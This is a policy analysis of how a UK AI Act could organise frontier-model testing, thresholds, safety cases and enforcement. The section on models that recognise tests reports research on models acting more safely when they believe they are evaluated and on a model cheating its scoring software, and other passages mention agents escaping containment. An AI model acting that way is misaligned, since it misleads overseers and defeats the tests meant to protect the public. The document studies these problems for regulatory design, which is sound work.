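### Should AISI become the regulator?

ControlAI, the group behind Sobel's shutdown clause, wants to combine the roles that the business committee would separate. It proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator under what was then the science department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues instead that AISI should remain a technical body without regulatory powers. It accepts that frontier AI may eventually need a new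 regulator, and notes a debate about whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill.

The usual argument for separating testing from enforcement is that developers cooperate more with a tester that can't penalise them. Today an engineer at an AI company can tell AISI that a safeguard sometimes fails and ask for help. If AISI could fine the company, the engineer would probably have to ask a lawyer first.

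Separate offices don't solve this problem by themselves. If AISI must pass everything it learns to the regulator, the engineer has the same reason to stay quiet, but if it may pass nothing, the regulator has to discover the fault again, perhaps after release. The Act would need to specify which findings AISI must share with the regulator. A reasonable rule would require AISI to report any result above a limit set by ministers, and any immediate danger to the public, while letting it keep early research and minor faults confidential. Developers would lose some of the confidentiality they have now, but they would know in advance which findings could lead to enforcement.

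Making AISI a regulator would limit its scientific freedom, which is a stronger objection than it first appears. AISI publicly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and was wrong. A research institute can survive such a mistake and learn from it. If a regulator had used the same forecast to approve a model, lawyers would quote it in court. Regulators tend to respond to that risk by sticking to methods they can defend, but AI tests go out of date too quickly for this to work. AISI would also find it harder to publish a worrying result early if publication could be seen as the first step in a case against a named company.

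In July, agents that AISI was testing accidentally reached the real internet. This is another reason to separate the body that tests from the body that decides, because AISI shouldn't judge whether it has itself broken the containment rules. British aviation has a similar division. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch establishes the causes of crashes without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines.

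The main argument against separation is that a second public body would compete for scarce staff. Very few people can design a hard cyber range or tell a genuine success from a lucky one, and AI companies can pay them far more than the civil service does. The business committee itself warns that Britain cannot manage AI safety unless the government assembles the right skills.

AISI is large for its field but small for a national testing service. The Associated Press's rough figure of $80 million a year covers AISI's research as well as its testing, and only part of the new money in the Budget is for testing.

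If a separate regulator makes the decisions, the amount of testing AISI can still do depends on whether the regulator repeats AISI's tests or relies on them. Suppose, for illustration, that AISI has 100 specialists who together test 15 models a year. If the regulator recruits 40 of them to repeat the tests, AISI can test only nine models. If it instead relies on AISI's tests and recruits five who can read the results critically, AISI can still test about 14. Those five have to be good enough, however, to notice when AISI is wrong.

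A merged body would also work faster, because its testers could alert the enforcement team the same day and developers would deal with one set of officials. If the two bodies were separate, the Act could reduce delays by requiring AISI to help the regulator within a fixed number of days and by allowing staff secondments between them.

On balance, the business committee seems right to separate testing from decision-making, provided its regulator is small and does not build a second laboratory. The July accident would justify some separation even if developers were as open with a regulator as they are with AISI. The staffing objection is serious, but it applies mainly to a regulator that runs its own tests.

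### Private evaluators

Private firms could add testing capacity without enlarging either public body. The business committee also sees checking AI systems as a potential export industry for Britain. This gives the government two aims that can conflict, since ministers would want British evaluators to win customers and also to test those customers' systems strictly.

The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a recognised body checks that an evaluator is competent and independent before the law accepts its results. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service already does this for laboratories and inspection bodies. Accrediting AI evaluators would be harder because testing methods change so often. A firm that proved its skill on last year's cyber ranges might not know how to test newer agents. Accreditation would probably have to expire quickly and include a practical exercise, such as finding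 faults that AISI had planted in a model.

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way for people to report misconduct. Under an early draft of SB 813, introduced there the same year, the state's Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would follow its own plan for keeping risks acceptably low. The developer of a certified model would have a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

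SB 813's approach would let a private organisation both propose the acceptable level of risk and check whether a model met it. The Attorney General's approval would be required, but the Attorney General could easily end up choosing between plans that only the organisations proposing them fully understood. If developers could then pick their certifier, the one with the least demanding plan would have an advantage. The legal defence would make this more serious, because an injured person could lose a case due to a certificate that the developer had bought. A register like the one in AB 1405 fits the British committee's scheme more easily, since it controls who may audit and leaves ministers to set the limits.

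The harder problem is that an evaluator paid by the developer can lose money by reporting faults. Suppose an evaluator earns £1 million a year from Kestrel's developer and hopes for four more annual contracts. It has found a fault that would delay the launch. Reporting the fault carries a 50 per cent chance of losing the client, an expected loss of £2 million. Playing it down carries a 10 per cent chance that the truth comes out and costs the evaluator £5 million in other business, an expected loss of £500,000, or a quarter as much. For penalties alone to make reporting the less costly choice, exposure would have to cost more than £20 million or be more than 40 per cent likely.

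Illinois's audit law forbids fees that depend on the findings, but a similar rule would not help here, because the evaluator receives this year's £1 million whatever it writes and is under pressure to be lenient to win next year's contract. A British Act could remove most of that pressure by having the regulator choose the evaluator for each model and pay it from a levy on developers. Developers could then not reward a lenient evaluator with more work. They would probably object that the regulator might send them someone slow or unqualified, so they should be able to reject an evaluator for a stated conflict of interest or a lack of relevant skill.

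Public funding does not remove every conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in its September letter to Narayan. ARIA doesn't test models for the government, but the same small group of people moves between companies, public bodies and private evaluators. An Act could require all testers to declare their financial interests and to wait before joining a company they had examined.

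### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators would be embedded in the companies over a long period, so that they could watch a model develop instead of receiving it shortly before launch. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reported that the proposal was one part of a three-part plan for slowing the technology to a "balanced rate", which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that Amodei published a second essay in November with principles for legislation, which included testing, auditing and independent evaluators.

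This arrangement would suit the problems of 2026 better than a test just before release. An on-site evaluator could see how staff used an unreleased model, whether a training run was going wrong, and what happened after a monitoring tool raised an alert. METR's investigators reached OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face.

The companies' pledges remain voluntary. A company that gives an evaluator access can later restrict or end it, and would normally require a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators who share an office with company staff for a year may also become reluctant to cause trouble for them. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, but it would mean replacing them just as they had learned how the company worked.

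A statute could strengthen the role of embedded evaluators by giving them a right to enter, a say in what they examine, and protection from removal for an unwelcome finding. They would also need permission to take a serious concern straight to the regulator. OpenAI's staff let the cyber evaluation continue after the June alert. An embedded evaluator who disagreed but was allowed to speak only to OpenAI would have had to raise the objection with the company that had just dismissed the warning.

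## The standard a model must meet

An embedded evaluator who objects to Kestrel's launch needs a rule to cite, and "standard" can mean two kinds of rule. A standard for the test governs how testers work, including how often they run the model, which tools they give it and what records they keep. A standard for the model sets how much danger is acceptable.

An Act needs to set a standard for the model as well as a standard for the test. If it covered only the test, Kestrel's developer could carry out a flawless study of the model's ability to break into computer systems, file it, and release the model whatever the results. The developer could also use a weak test to claim that the model met its standard, unless the Act set requirements for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified.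 Work on standards for the test is further along, but still at an early stage.

### Standards for the test

The Lords committee that reported on large language models in 2024 wanted "accredited standards and common auditing methods" as an immediate priority, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Frontier testing still has no settled standards or methods of this kind. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI test their models but objected that its methods differed from those of its American counterpart. If the two institutes reached different results, a developer could reasonably ask which to believe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

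Several groups are developing guidance and standards for testing AI models and managing their risks. A network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes that such standards normally go through several years of review and voting. In June, American standards bodies invited participants to join a separate effort on managing risks from frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

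As of 4 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to have published the proposals for international standards that 10 Downing Street promised before the Miami G20 meeting. Its closest publication is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a 12 October post on the practices that developers most urgently need, especially for risks that now arise while they are still building a model. AISI hopes this work "could later inform formal technical standards" but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

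The diplomacy suggests that the proposals will be modest. In September every G20 member backed American-led principles that favour existing sector regulators and rules about demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). A limit on an unreleased model's capabilities mostly concerns harm that has not happened yet. Narayan said on 3 December that Britain would work with India on technical standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. But few people know what form Burnham's compact will take, and he will probably avoid any major step in Miami, according to Politico's reporting in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. It seems much easier for the G20 to agree on a shared method of testing than on a shared limit on danger, so Parliament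 will probably have to set the limit itself.

### A fixed capability line

The simplest standard is a capability threshold, under which a developer may not release a model that can do a specified thing, or may release it only with specified protections. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, as Computer Weekly reported, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All the policies in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, used capability thresholds.

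The thresholds differ in strictness and in other ways, and the table paraphrases three of them. OpenAI's definition comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level for cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | "Many", "hardened" |
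| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly", "basic" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team with expert support to make and use new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as Covid-19 | "Significantly", "moderately" |

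OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do alone, so testers can assess it on a cyber range. Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model adds to human ability, so testers need trials with human volunteers or, in their place, expert judgement. A single statutory threshold for "dangerous capability" would have to use one or both of these measures.

Companies also differ in what crossing a threshold means. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level on 1 September 2026 and began a limited release two days later, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Its Critical level therefore triggers stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both companies may have judged correctly, but nobody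 outside Anthropic can check what it counts as significant help with a new weapon.

A numerical limit removes that vagueness, but a study may be too small to show whether a model exceeds it. Take the earlier example in which 30 per cent of novices completed a stage of an attack with Kestrel's help and 20 per cent did so without it. Suppose the law forbids a rise of more than 5 percentage points. If each group had 100 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the study can't show whether Kestrel exceeds the limit. The developer would need roughly 570 people in each group before a measured rise of 10 points would clearly exceed it. With a smaller study, the outcome depends on whether the law requires the developer to prove that the model is safe or the regulator to prove that it is dangerous.

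OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which is far easier to collect and measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure means better prediction. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before each new level. The levels would rest partly on perplexity, which the company regards as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

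Perplexity would make a poor legal threshold, partly because it depends on how a company's software divides text. If two companies' models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well overall, but one company's software divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other's into 2,000, a perplexity of 16 for the first model would correspond to 4 for the second. A regulator could correct for that by measuring per character. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal is more useful in suggesting that the first level should depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model.

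The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lets developers set their own limits on acceptable risk, subject to conditions. A company that signs the safety chapter must define measurable levels for each systemic risk, normally in terms of what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. The company must justify why it considers the risk acceptable and leave a margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It commits to proceeding with development and release only if it finds the risks acceptable.

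The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a company document with the same structure, covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It requires the company to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and then whether the risks are acceptable together. This is better than a promise to be careful, because the company has to commit to a threshold and the European AI Office can challenge its reasoning. But two companies can sign the same code and accept different amounts of risk, so a British Act that copied the code would leave open the first gap on the business committee's list.

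### A duty to do what is reasonable

British law already has a well-tried alternative to fixed limits. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers and manufacturers to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts take the meaning of that phrase mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road gave way. The judge weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and a company may leave out a precaution only if that burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

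The 1974 Act's test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose another month's work on Kestrel's safeguards would cost £2 million and prevent harm with an expected cost of £1 million. A company comparing the two sums would skip the work. Under the Act it would probably have to do it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate when lives are at risk. If the work cost £200 million, the company could probably leave it out. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but judges expect companies to accept a higher one when the danger is graver.

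Under section 40 of the Act, the accused in a prosecution must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a developer could not win simply because the evidence about its model was unclear.

Section 6 sets duties for physical products that are close to what a testing law for AI models would require. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work must make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and must carry out whatever testing is necessary for that purpose. The designer or manufacturer must also do any research needed to discover risks. Because these duties require as much testing as the product's safety demands, a manufacturer can't comply by completing a short list of tests and ignoring an obvious danger that isn't on it.

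Kestrel could arguably be such an article when it is built into a machine. The guide *Health and Safety at Work Act* quotes the start of the definition, "plant designed for use or operation, whether exclusively or not, by persons at work". Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances, and the definition also covers an article designed as a component of plant. A factory robot controlled by Kestrel is plainly plant, and a lawyer could argue that the copy of Kestrel inside it is a component. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that office workers use over the internet. The customer receives no object, and the Act defines supply as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, which does not describe a subscription to a remote service well.

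Even if a court read those words broadly, section 6 would not cover the main danger. It requires an article to be safe while a person at work is setting, using, cleaning or maintaining it, and someone who uses Kestrel at home to plan a break-in is not at work. The section might therefore protect a warehouse worker from a badly controlled robot, but it would do little to protect a hospital from an attack by a stranger. Ministers could not turn section 6 into a general AI testing law by issuing guidance.

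Parliament could borrow from section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. As originally enacted, the section required an article to be safe "when properly used", and a developer could have relied on that phrase whenever a user jailbroke its model. The present wording instead excludes only dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and after 2026 no large developer could call jailbreaks unforeseeable. Section 6 also holds an importer responsible for faults in the design of a foreign product, even though the importer had no control over the designer. A similar rule would make British firms responsible for design faults in the foreign open-weight models they offer to customers.

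Under a reasonableness duty, developers learn only slowly what the law requires, as regulators and courts deal with individual cases. The 1974 Act partly solves this problem through approved codes of practice. A company on trial that did not follow the relevant code must show that it met its duty in some other way. AISI's testing practices could serve the same purpose under an AI Act. A developer could depart from them, but it would need a good reason.

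Some of this language has already reached the industry. The principles that King Charles launched with leading AI companies on 4 December include the line "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that they were not intended to shape future regulation. A court can't enforce the principles, though it can enforce a duty worded like section 6.

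### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company that creates the danger has to write it. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. The government introduced the offshore requirement after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

Kestrel's developer would start with one claim, for instance that public access to the model through its website does not raise the risk of a serious cyber-attack above the legal limit. It would then divide the claim into parts that evidence can support. Kestrel might be unable to complete an attack on a defended network. If it can, its safeguards might stop nearly everyone who asks it to. If somebody gets past the safeguards, the developer might notice and close the account before the attack is finished. For each part, the developer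 would supply test results, explain why they apply to real use, and list what could make the argument fail.

This method suits general-purpose models because it combines the separate tests. A high capability score does not prevent release if the developer has strong evidence about its safeguards. A regulator can also see from the case which evidence the decision depends on. If Kestrel were an open-weight model, the parts of the case about safeguards and closing accounts would no longer apply, and the developer would have to show either that Kestrel lacked the ability or that releasing it added little to the danger.

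However, a written argument can look stronger than it is. Suppose each of three barriers in Kestrel's case stops 99 per cent of attacks. One attack in a million gets through if the barriers fail independently, but one in a hundred does if the same attacks defeat all three. A shared weakness is quite likely, because developers often train refusals and classifiers on similar examples.

The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious hazards that careful study would have revealed. An AI company under commercial pressure could make the same mistake about a model that resembles its last one. A regulator therefore needs staff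 who can challenge a developer's safety case. Somebody must also decide what "acceptably safe" means, and without a limit in law, developers would set the standard for their own safety cases.

### What a clean result can prove

All three forms depend on test results, and small numbers of runs support much weaker conclusions than they seem to.

Suppose testers give Kestrel 300 opportunities to do something prohibited, and it never does. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on *p*:

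1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that Kestrel fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. When a test produces no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. If customers use Kestrel 10 million times, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 100,000 failures. The real number may be far smaller, or even zero, but the test hasn't shown that.

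By the same rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million attempts. Testers can afford that many for short questions that software can mark. But each GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168, so 3 million runs would cost about $500 million.

A result with some successes can be just as imprecise. Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 attacks in 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 65 per cent. The newer version completed 6 in 10, twice as many. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still get at least six by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

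Small tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at Zero Energy, which implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that it succeeds more than about 78 per cent of the time under those conditions. A dozen runs can therefore establish that a model has a dangerous ability, but even hundreds of runs without a success leave considerable doubt about whether the model lacks it. A statute should treat the two kinds of result differently.

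These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of later requests, but an attacker's requests are not random. Suppose one phrase in a million gets past Kestrel's safeguards. Testers who try 300 random phrases have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding one. An attacker who searches until he finds one can use it every time, and once he posts it online, so can everyone else. The failure rate among people with bad intentions may then approach 100 per cent, even though the test accurately measured the rate for random requests.

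The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If testers ran ten different tasks 30 times each, and Kestrel always behaved the same way on any one task, the 300 runs would provide only ten independent pieces of evidence. The upper bound would rise from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. If the correlation between repeats of a task were only 0.1, the 300 runs would be equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound would be nearly 4 per cent. In an extreme case in July, about 1,200 supposedly isolated runs of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages with each other.

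A developer can also get a clean result by repeating the test. If Kestrel's true failure rate is 1 per cent, a test of 300 runs produces no failures about 5 per cent of the time. A developer that makes a trivial change after each bad result and tests again has a 63 per cent chance of at least one clean result within 20 tests. The standard should therefore require the developer to fix the number and choice of runs in advance and report every attempt. It should also require testers to report how many distinct tasks they used, since a large number of runs can come from only a few tasks.

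### Models that recognise tests or cheat on them

Even a large, fairly drawn sample can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. The o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a set of tests.

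Part of this improvement may have come from the models recognising tests, which they also became better at doing. During an experimental OpenAI training run aimed at improving ability, with no special training against deception, the share of test runs in which the model wrote that it was probably being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. When the researchers altered models' written reasoning, models that took the situation for a test performed fewer covert actions, and models that took it for real performed more. The study used artificial situations. It could count only the awareness that a model put into words, so the true rate may be higher.

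A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a legal test. Suppose Kestrel breaks a rule in 10 per cent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, the testers measure a rate of 9.8 per cent, which is nearly right. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they measure 7.9 per cent. If a later version recognises 90 per cent, they measure 1 per cent, and the developer could report a roughly tenfold improvement even though the model breaks the rule just as often in customers' real tasks.

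Cheating can also make a test result depend on how testers score the cheating. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol sometimes cheated by exploiting the way software marked its work. Depending on how METR scored those runs, the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

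If an Act had set the threshold at 40 hours, a working week, the same runs would have put Sol above or below it depending on whether cheating counted as failure. Counting it as failure makes sense when the test is meant to show whether the model can do the job it was given. But an attacker doesn't care how a model gets into a network, so for a cyber threshold the ability to find a forbidden shortcut may be part of the danger. Parliament or a regulator would have to settle the scoring rule before anyone ran the test, because otherwise the developer and the regulator could each justify the figure they preferred.

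### Can a release decision rest on such measures?

The case against is serious. If a regulator blocked Kestrel because of one score, it could be wrong by a factor of 24, and the company would lose months of sales. Approving Kestrel on the same basis might give the public confidence that the evidence did not justify. Raconteur reports that some critics think tests like AISI's can't justify declaring any model safe or unsafe.

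At present, the developer decides whether to release a model. It relies on the same imperfect tests that a statute would, has a commercial interest in the result, and can rewrite its own thresholds. A statute can improve on this without making the measurements more certain, but it has to settle in advance what happens when they are uncertain and who must produce better evidence.

That reply supports a law that prevents unrestricted release when a sound test shows a dangerous ability, but treats a clean test as only part of the evidence for allowing release. A model could not pass just by scoring below a set number, and the developer would have to make the rest of the case. The Act could require developers to reduce serious risks so far as is reasonably practicable, place the burden of proof on them, and require a safety case showing how they had met the duty. A few fixed limits would still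 be useful for catastrophic harms, where ministers may decide that no commercial benefit justifies the risk. The Tony Blair Institute recommends that a frontier bill delegate details such as thresholds and evaluation metrics, which would let officials revise the limits as tests improved.

A duty of reasonable practicability requires less than proof that a model will never cause a disaster. Nobody can prove that, so developers would be right to call a law that demanded it a ban. A developer can meet part of the duty by limiting how many people use the model at first. After 300 clean tests, the company might let vetted customers use Kestrel 10,000 times under close monitoring. If 1 per cent of those uses failed, staff could probably catch and correct the 100 failures. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for that kind of use would fall to about 0.03 per cent, and the company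 could admit more customers.

The early customers would be less hostile than later ones, so the company would still need experts to attack the safeguards before opening Kestrel to everyone. An open-weight developer can't admit users in stages, so it would have to make its whole case before release, using the weaker evidence from tests alone.

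## What follows from a failed test

If AISI found, two weeks before launch, that Kestrel could take over a defended company network and that its safeguards barely slowed an attacker, no British law in force in early December 2026 would require the developer to respond. The developer could fix the fault, postpone the launch or release the model anyway. SCL reports that the regulator proposed by the business committee could pause training, block a release or suspend a service. An Act would have to specify what evidence officials need to use each power, how quickly they must use it, and how the developer can challenge its use.

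A statute should base controls on a model on how dangerous the model is, and base fines and prosecutions on what the developer did. A developer that tests honestly and reports an alarming result has done its duty. If that result led straight to a fine, developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

### From publication to prosecution

The table suggests a workable rule for each consequence, from mildest to most severe.

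| Consequence | Evidence needed | Speed | Developer's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A result that the tester has checked and the developer has had a chance to correct | Days or weeks, normally after a fix | Notice beforehand, then judicial review |
| Duty to fix and retest | A fault that a second tester can reproduce | Hours for a serious jailbreak, otherwise weeks | Tribunal appeal, which pauses the duty unless the danger is urgent |
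| Conditions on use | A sound test showing a risk that the condition would reduce | Days | Tribunal appeal, with the conditions in force meanwhile |
| Delayed release | Reasonable grounds to suspect serious danger, or a gap in the required evidence | Before the launch date | Tribunal hearing within about two weeks |
| Suspension of a service | Strong evidence of serious harm that milder measures won't prevent | Hours | Tribunal hearing within days |
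| Halt to training | Signs of danger in the run itself, such as an escape from the sandbox | Hours | Tribunal hearing within days, and automatic expiry |
| Fine | Proof, on the balance of probabilities, that the company broke a duty | Months | Full appeal on the facts and the amount |
| Criminal liability | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including intent or recklessness | A year or more | Trial, then the criminal appeal courts |

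A longer suspension should also require stronger evidence. Suppose Kestrel's service is worth £2 million a day to its developer and customers, and officials suspect a fault that would lead to a £500 million attack unless the service stops. If the fault can be fixed in three days, the suspension costs £6 million and is worthwhile if the suspicion is more than 1.2 per cent likely to be right. A six-month suspension costs about £360 million, so the likelihood would have to exceed 72 per cent. Officials could reasonably suspend the service for three days on a credible warning, but they would need a proper investigation to justify suspending it for months.

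A short halt to training may do less damage than a suspension, because no customer loses a service and the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint. If Kestrel's 10,000 chips cost £2 an hour each, a halt still wastes about £480,000 a day.

### Appeals

Even without an appeal clause, a developer could ask the High Court for judicial review. The judge would ask whether the regulator had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure and reached a rational decision. The judge would not normally reassess whether Kestrel was dangerous, so judicial review would be a weak protection for a company whose main complaint is that the test was wrong.

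Fair procedure usually requires officials to hear from the company before they act against it. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled against a Treasury order that had shut the Iranian Bank Mellat out of London's financial markets, partly because ministers had not given the bank a chance to respond first. In a real emergency, officials can act first and hear objections afterwards.

Health and safety law offers a better model for appeals about test results. Under the 1974 Act, an inspector can order an employer to correct a breach or prohibit a dangerous activity. An appeal to a tribunal automatically pauses an order to correct a breach, but a prohibition stays in force unless the tribunal lifts it. In 2013 inspectors prohibited the use of stairways to the helideck on a Chevron installation in the North Sea because the metal looked badly corroded. Chevron had the metal tested and it passed. The Supreme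 Court held in 2018 that the tribunal could consider that later result.

An AI developer should have the same right to bring a better test. This would be a wider appeal than the Online Safety Act gives, since the Upper Tribunal reviews Ofcom's penalties on the narrower principles of judicial review. AISI's test questions may be secret, which would complicate an appeal. A judge could let a security-cleared lawyer examine them for the developer, but the lawyer could not then discuss them freely with the company's engineers.

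### A hosted model whose safeguards fail

A month after Kestrel's release, somebody posts a jailbreak online that gets the model to help with attacks on hospital networks. The model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can still change or stop every copy. AISI might need only an hour to reproduce the jailbreak. The regulator could then order the developer to block it within 24 hours and, until then, to let only vetted customers use the model for security work.

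The regulator should suspend the service only if the block fails or the developer does nothing. Even then, it should suspend only the affected function where possible, because a hospital that drafts its discharge letters with Kestrel needs its other functions. If a cloud company resells the model, the suspension order has to name that company too. The retest should include variations on the jailbreak, since a filter that recognises only the posted wording would pass a test that used the same words.

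The regulator also has to learn of misuse quickly. In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that the incident reporting rules ministers were considering might apply only to operators of essential services, ITPro reported. If so, the regulator might first hear of Kestrel's misuse from a hospital that had been unable to defend itself, even though the developer could have seen the misuse in its own records days earlier. A developer that knew of misuse and did not report it should face a fine.

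### An open-weight model already downloaded

Suspension achieves much less if the developer has published Kestrel's weights. If 20,000 people have downloaded them and 99 per cent obey a removal order, 200 people still have copies, and any of them can upload the model again. The regulator could still stop British firms from hosting it, warn likely targets and make the developer withhold the next version.

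Publishing a failed test result is the mildest consequence for a hosted model, but it can be the most harmful one for a downloadable model such as Kestrel. Criminals could learn from a detailed report what Kestrel can do for them, and the developer can't fix the copies they already have. Officials would have to tell defenders privately first and give the public only a general warning.

A regulator cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, so it should be able to delay an open-weight release on weaker evidence than it would need to delay a hosted one. The regulator can lift a delay that proves mistaken. In the meantime, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service, which would give customers most of the benefit and let testers gather more evidence.

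Delaying the release of a model's weights is hard on researchers and small firms that need the weights themselves, and officials could turn the delay into a ban by repeatedly renewing it. The order should therefore expire after, say, 60 days unless the regulator proves its case to a tribunal. If the tribunal sides with the developer, the regulator should have a few days to appeal before the weights are released, because winning an appeal after that would be useless.

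### A model that fails in internal use abroad

In the last case, an American developer uses Kestrel's successor only in its California offices, and the model breaks out of its sandbox. There is no British service to suspend, and a British order to stop training would probably have no effect on servers in the United States.

The regulator could ask the company's London office for records, alert the American authorities and warn the operators of British power stations and hospitals. It could also block a later release in Britain until the company had explained the escape and repeated the test. The regulator should need little evidence to issue a warning, because waiting for proof could leave British networks exposed. It will often depend on the company's own report, so a prompt and honest report should reduce any penalty.

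Even ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Alex Sobel's private member's bill, creates no offence for work done wholly outside the UK. It does cover work if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps happens in the UK. An American laboratory could therefore be covered if its London team ran part of a training project on servers in Texas.

### How large a fine

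Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can incur a fine by breaching the Act's duties, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The Commission must let the developer respond first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

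| Law | Maximum | Company with £100 million turnover | Company with £20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | €15 million | £600 million |
| Online Safety Act | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million | £18 million | £2 billion |
| ControlAI's draft of the Sobel bill | 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, plus a daily fine for a continuing offence | £18 million, plus up to about £14,000 a day | £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million a day |
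| California's SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | $1 million | $1 million |

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model developer under the AI Act, a power it has had for only four months. The Online Safety Act doesn't regulate general-purpose models as such, and Ofcom does not appear to have fined any company for how it tested one. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but over personal data, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

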